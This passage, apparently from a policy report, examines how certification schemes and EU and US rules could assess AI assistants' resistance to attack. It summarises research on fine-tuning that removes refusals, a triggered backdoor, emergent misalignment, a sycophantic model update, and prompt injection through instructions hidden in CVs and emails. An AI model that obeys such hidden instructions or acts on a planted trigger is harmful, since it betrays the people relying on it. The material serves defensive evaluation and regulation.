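For network devices, Patel recommends a command that shows administrators whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration. An assistant could have a similar command that compares fingerprints of its weights, system prompt, filters and tool descriptions with the certified ones. The command would detect a changed prompt but not show how the change affects security. For a rented model, it would work only if the supplier provided a fingerprint that customers could trust.

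### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Customer fine-tuning has the best experimental evidence. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 1.8% of the requests before fine-tuning and to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. That fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's public service.

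Harmless training data also raised the rate. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. This second result matters more for certification, because an honest customer could cause it without noticing. The models are old, however. Suppliers can also screen training data for harmful examples, but that would not stop harmless data from having this effect.

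Newer models are still vulnerable. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft weakened the refusals of 15 open models with a single training prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. They had each model write several answers and rewarded the answers that complied most fully. The attack success rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 13% to 93% on a test with 44 categories of harmful requests, most of them unrelated to fake news. The attack was deliberate, so the result doesn't show how ordinary customisation affects refusals.

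Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that refusal tests do not measure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a laboratory that repeated only its refusal tests could have missed the change.

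In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model gave such answers less than 0.1% of the time without the trigger and about half the time with it. A laboratory that did not know the trigger would probably have classified the change as minor.

### Why a minor change to a model is hard to define

According to CCDB, no fixed method separates minor from major changes even in ordinary software, because the size of an edit doesn't determine how much it affects assurance. But a programmer who changes a firewall's logging function can usually show which other functions use it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, may change every weight in a model slightly, and nobody can trace how those changes affect the way it handles one kind of email.

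A simplified example shows why the size of a change says little about its effect under attack. Suppose a filter computes a score from 10,000 features of an email, each either +1 or −1, by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the results. An update changes every weight by 0.001, some up and some down. On an email whose features are unrelated to these changes, most of the effects cancel out and the score moves by about

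0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1.

If every feature has the sign that matches its weight's change, the effects add up instead, and the score moves by

0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

The update can therefore barely change the scores of ordinary emails but change the score of a specially constructed one a hundred times as much. An attacker can find such an email by hill climbing, without knowing the weights, as in attacks on fingerprint systems. Small changes can also accumulate across the many inputs of large models, although these models are not simple sums.

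CCDB's existing examples of minor changes could also mislead a certification body. CCDB considers a source code change minor for a product certified at EAL1, because the evidence at that level does not include the code. By the same reasoning, a developer could replace all of a model's weights and report that no document had changed. CCDB also treats a change to software outside the target of evaluation as probably minor if the interface stays the same. Language models all accept and return text, so a developer who had left the model outside the target could replace it with another company's and still call the change minor.

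That exchange would be harmless if the laboratory had tested the tool layer on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes. If any verdict depended on the model's own resistance to attack, a cautious certification body should treat every change to the weights as major until attack tests on the new version suggest otherwise. A developer who changes the model every ten weeks would then need a re-evaluation each time.

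### Certifying the process and repeating the tests

Patel suggests that a scheme for constantly changing software might certify the process that produces new versions and examine only a sample of them. For the mail assistant, the laboratory could check that the developer records every change, runs agreed attack tests before release and can restore the previous version within an hour. EUCC's patch procedure already applies this idea in narrow cases.

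A well-run process can still release a bad model. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release and got good results from both automatic evaluations and user trials, but none of the tests that decided the release measured how much the model flattered users. Sampling can also let a bad model through. If the laboratory examines one version in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the only one with a serious flaw.

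Automatically repeating a fixed test set closes that gap, because a computer can send the same 200 malicious emails to every new version overnight. This reliably detects an update that broadly restores an old weakness, but it detects small increases in the failure rate less reliably. If an update raises the failure rate on emails of this kind from zero to 1%, the new version still has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing all 200. A fixed set also misses other kinds of attack, and each repetition gives the developer another opportunity to adjust the model to the test.

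### Continuous attacks and short-lived certificates

People who keep attacking the current version can find weaknesses that a fixed set of test attacks misses. A scheme could pay for successful attacks, as Anthropic does for its classifiers, and publish the number of attempts, hours spent and successes for each version. It should keep the exact wording of a successful attack private until the developer has fixed the weakness. EUCC similarly restricts details of how to exploit a vulnerability.

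The results depend on how many people take part and how long a version stays in use. If high-risk vulnerabilities were as hard to find as in Anthropic's final system, at one per 1,736 hours, testers who spent a combined 100 hours a week for ten weeks would have about a 44% chance (1 − e^(−1000/1736)) of finding one before the next release. A page may therefore report no successes only because few skilled people have tried. It also omits vulnerabilities that attackers keep secret because they can earn more by exploiting them.

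Short-lived certificates limit how long an outdated verdict can mislead buyers. If a serious attack becomes known at a random moment in a certificate's life, the certificate has on average half its term left, which is 45 days for a 90-day certificate and two and a half years for a five-year one. However, a shorter term does not help detect attacks before the certificate expires. Renewal would also have to be quick, since an eight-week evaluation for every 90-day certificate would keep a laboratory busy with one product for most of the year. Repeating only the automated tests would save time, but it would also renew certificates for products with flaws those tests miss.

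Patel also considers certifying a small, stable core while everything around it changes. The mail assistant's tool layer could hold a five-year certificate, with ordinary maintenance when its code changes, while a separate statement about the model's resistance to attack expires after 90 days or when its weights next change, whichever comes first. The long certificate would cover only harms that the tool layer can block. The tool layer would not detect an update that made the assistant write false summaries or give employees dangerous advice, so buyers would have to rely on the short-lived statement for those harms.

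## What existing schemes and laws certify

Developers seek security certificates because customers want them or because they help to meet a legal duty. Under EU law, for example, a cybersecurity certificate can count as evidence of compliance for some AI systems. How much a buyer can learn from a certificate depends on whether the evaluator examined the product's declared functions, the developer's working methods or the product's resistance to attack.

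### The AI Act's duty to resist attack

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its security rules to high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems for recruitment, credit assessment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, and safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. An assistant that ranks job applications would be high-risk, though the mail assistant normally would not. An applicant could attack the ranking assistant by hiding an instruction in a CV to rank that CV first.

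Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act does not specify what attack potential a system must withstand, how long it must be tested or what rate of successful attacks is acceptable.

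For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance. Providers of biometric systems can do so only if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, and runs its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. The recruitment assistant's provider could therefore declare it secure even if no outsider has tried to mislead it with a CV.

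Under separate rules in the Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing, which means attacking the model to find serious risks. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The Act lets providers do the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 calls for them to use independent evaluators as well, except in cases such as when a provider cannot find qualified ones.

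The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As Legal 500 points out, these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready.

A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Authorities will therefore have to decide whether new weights are a significant design change, much as certification bodies have to decide whether new weights are a major change to a certified product.

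### What a certificate is worth under Article 42

Article 42 of the AI Act gives certified systems a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume they comply unless there is evidence to the contrary. The certificate must come from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act whose references have appeared in the Official Journal, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 42*. The presumption covers the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only "to the extent covered by the certification", in the words of the summary in the European Commission's *Article 42*. It does not affect the requirements for accuracy and robustness, as the AI Act's preamble states in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*.

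Suppose the recruitment assistant's certificate covers its login page, access control and log, and the developer kept the model outside the security functions. The provider could use the certificate to show that strangers cannot open the applicants' files. The provider would still need other evidence that the assistant resists hidden instructions in CVs.

A tool layer would not help much here, because the recruitment assistant normally outputs rankings and a permission check cannot detect that one has been manipulated. To obtain a presumption that covers this attack, the developer would have to declare the model's resistance as a security function and have a laboratory test it.

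### Basic, substantial and high

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) defines three assurance levels for certificates. EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, uses the upper two and ties them to the five steps of vulnerability analysis.

| Level | Attacks the evaluation is meant to address | Minimum evaluation under the Act | Steps in EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of technical documentation | Not available |
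| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests of the security functions | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | As above, plus penetration tests of resistance to skilled attackers | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |

At the basic level, a scheme may let developers assess their own products and issue a statement of conformity. Article 42 of the AI Act accepts such statements as well as certificates, so a future AI scheme could in principle create a legal presumption without an independent test. EUCC does not allow self-assessment. It also exceeds the Cybersecurity Act's minimum at the substantial level, because evaluators run penetration tests even at AVA_VAN.1.

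A "high" certificate under EU law can require less resistance to attack than "high" in the Common Criteria's points table. A product needs to resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers to pass AVA_VAN.3, which is enough for a "high" EUCC certificate. The supermarket checkout could therefore qualify, even though the thief's sticker fools it. Buyers would need to look up the AVA_VAN step, because the EU's "high" level covers products ranging from this checkout to a smart card that resists the strongest attackers in the table.

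AI developers would also have difficulty reaching the top two steps, AVA_VAN.4 and 5. EUCC normally reserves these for smart cards and similar devices, hardware with tamper-resistant enclosures, and products with a listed protection profile that includes them. Other products qualify only in exceptional, justified cases. The restriction is sensible for AI as long as laboratories have no shared record of attacks. The points table in ISO/IEC 25959 might be a starting point for image recognition.

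In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would set a default of 12 months for developing a new scheme. EUCC took about four and a half years from the Commission's request to adoption. Faster drafting would suit AI if experts can agree on attack methods in that time. The proposal would also allow certificates for an organisation's overall security. These would show how well a company protects its computers and handles incidents, but not whether its model follows instructions hidden in a CV.

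### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

Most providers will probably use a harmonised standard instead of a certificate to show compliance with Article 15. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting one, prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves the security of the surrounding servers and software to other standards.

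The provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures, and tests them. For each main type of attack, such as data poisoning or adversarial examples, the draft groups the measures into five stages: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For the recruitment assistant, "detect" could mean looking for invisible text in CVs, and "control" could mean limiting how much one document can affect the rest of the ranking.

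The draft's definitions fit several attacks on language models. The draft classifies an instruction hidden in a document as an indirect prompt injection, separate from one that a user types. Its definition of data poisoning includes manipulating data that a system retrieves while in use, so a false note planted in an assistant's memory would count. However, the draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", and a provider might argue that a large printed sticker is not small. The draft's definition of model evasion covers such attacks without limiting the size of the perturbation.

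The draft's chapter on testing has clauses on adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team tests (in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would) and acceptance criteria. This brings the draft closer to attack-based evaluation than a list of development practices would be. But the contents list shows only about a page on threats against generative models, compared with more than two on data poisoning, so providers of language models may have to work out many details themselves.

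A provider can also replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. Some flexibility is necessary, because no technique reliably prevents prompt injection. But if the provider assesses its own compliance, nobody outside the company has to approve the alternative before the system goes on sale. The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

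CEN members began their formal enquiry into the draft on 7 May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the German consultation. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive, in which case the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. A weakness that reviewers find in the testing clauses could therefore remain in the first version, and providers who follow that version could still receive a presumption of conformity.

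The standards were already late. The Commission had asked for them by April 2025 and then by August 2025. According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reported in Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, one harmonised standard had appeared in October 2026 and the rest were still under development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the published standard as EN 18286, on quality management. The standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns the provider's procedures, but not with the cybersecurity duty in Article 15.

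### AI products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The mail assistant is more likely to come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including apps and the remote processing they depend on. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market, and its manufacturer must test its security regularly and fix any weaknesses. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission announced the first supporting standard on 18 November 2026 in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

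The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. If David C is right about prompt injection, every assistant built on a language model has a known weakness. A developer could still argue that attackers cannot effectively use it when the tool layer blocks harmful actions. Without that protection, the argument would be hard to defend once someone has published a working attack.

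Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, including ordinary mail assistants, while firewalls require an independent assessment. A mail assistant that reads strangers' emails and can open the company's files may expose as much information as a faulty firewall, but the rules match the older view of which products protect a network.

High-risk AI systems can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements and the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. According to Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, the AI Act's assessment procedure applies. As an exception, makers of more sensitive products cannot use the AI Act's self-assessment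 to avoid a stricter check under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. These reports could give evaluators some of the data they lack about attacks on AI products in use, if the authorities share the technical details with laboratories.

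### Baseline requirements and audit catalogues

Several European documents concentrate on how developers work. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles for five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. Among other things, developers must identify and protect their assets, secure their suppliers, document data, models and prompts, and monitor the system's behaviour. ETSI has since turned this specification (TS 104 223) into a European standard (EN 304 223) with the same principles.

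The ninth principle requires appropriate testing and evaluation. The UK government code of practice from which ETSI developed its requirements makes testing before release mandatory but only recommends using independent security testers. A developer can follow that code by having its own staff attack the assistant. This evidence would be useful, but a buyer would have to trust the developer to report the failures.

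In 2021, Germany's BSI published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. It covers security, robustness and other areas such as data quality, reliability and bias. The provider describes its controls, and an independent auditor reports whether they are suitable or, in a more demanding audit, whether they worked over a period. For the mail assistant, the auditor might confirm that the developer assessed new attacks every quarter and acted on the results. The developer would run the attack tests, and the auditor would examine the records.

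BSI's draft successor, A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture), covers a wider range of systems. *A5* (2026), by the German security consultancy usd, describes it as a framework for everyone who develops, operates or oversees AI systems. The framework's first criteria form a baseline module that does not depend on a particular technology or use. BSI accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026.

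The audit method follows BSI's established catalogue for cloud services and ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors. ISAE 3000 governs how auditors gather evidence and report their conclusions, but it does not require attacks on a model. A criterion in A5 could still require them, but it would have to specify who carries them out and how much effort they involve, because ISAE 3000 leaves both open.

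Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports three new commercial schemes, for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management. "BSI" here probably means the British Standards Institution, not the German agency. A good result under the performance scheme would not show that a model resists attack.

### Measures in the United States

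NIAP requires exact conformance to its protection profiles, so a developer cannot get a US certificate for a language model's resistance to prompt injection until a suitable profile exists. The Common Criteria Users Forum's March 2026 list of technical communities included no community that could write a profile for AI in general.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance but does not certify AI products. In 2025 it updated its classification of attacks on machine learning and proposed "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. An overlay lists the controls an organisation should select, such as restrictions on who may change a model, but does not assess particular models.

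NIST's experiments support testing with new attacks. In January 2025 its AI safety institute reported AgentDojo tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. When the researchers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Nasr and colleagues later found a similar gap between prepared and adaptive attacks, so a US profile with a fixed list of emails would also understate how often attacks can succeed.

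On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the practices concern agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are voluntary and address the developer's process. They could make attack tests safer to run, but they do not set a level of attack resistance for products.

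Illinois' SB 315 relies on audits. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before auditing systems for compliance with state law, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A registry can help a company check who an auditor is, but enrolment does not show that the auditor can break a language model. An auditor can also review a developer's records thoroughly without attacking the system, so buyers need to know what each audit involved.

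### The search for a certified language model

Two brief web searches in late 2026 found no product certified under the Common Criteria whose evaluated boundary includes a language model. They did not cover the official lists of certified products, so one may still exist.

A complete check would be laborious because someone would have to read the products' security targets. A phone maker may have certified a whole device that includes a small language model for summarising messages, without declaring any security function that depends on the model. A useful search would therefore record both whether a model is inside the certified boundary and whether any declared security function depends on it.

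Zorz (2026) stresses in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that even a certified product may not be secure today.

### Who checks what

Of the schemes and laws below, only the two Common Criteria schemes always include attacks by an independent laboratory. The developer of an ordinary mail assistant does not have to apply for certification under either.

| Instrument | Main object of the check | Who checks | Attack tests |
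|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resistance to attack, without a fixed threshold | Usually the provider; in some cases a notified body | A notified body runs its own if the provider's are inadequate |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious risks from the model | The provider | Required; the voluntary code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EUCC | Declared functions, development process and resistance to attack | Laboratory and certification body | Always, by the laboratory |
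| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of the product and handling of vulnerabilities | The manufacturer for most products | Regular security tests, by the manufacturer |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Measures against attacks specific to AI | Depends on the AI Act's procedure | Clauses on adversarial and red-team tests |
| ETSI baseline requirements | Development process | No fixed assessor | Testing required; the UK code behind them recommends independent testers |
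| AIC4 | The provider's process and controls | Independent auditor | By the provider; the auditor examines the records |
| A5 (draft) | Trustworthiness of AI systems | Auditor under ISAE 3000 | None prescribed by ISAE 3000 |
| NIAP | Functions declared in a protection profile | Laboratory and NIAP | Always, but with a limited search |
| NIST guidance | The organisation's process and controls | No certifier | Voluntary |
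| California's AB 1405 (2025 version) | Enrolment and conduct of auditors | State agency | None prescribed |
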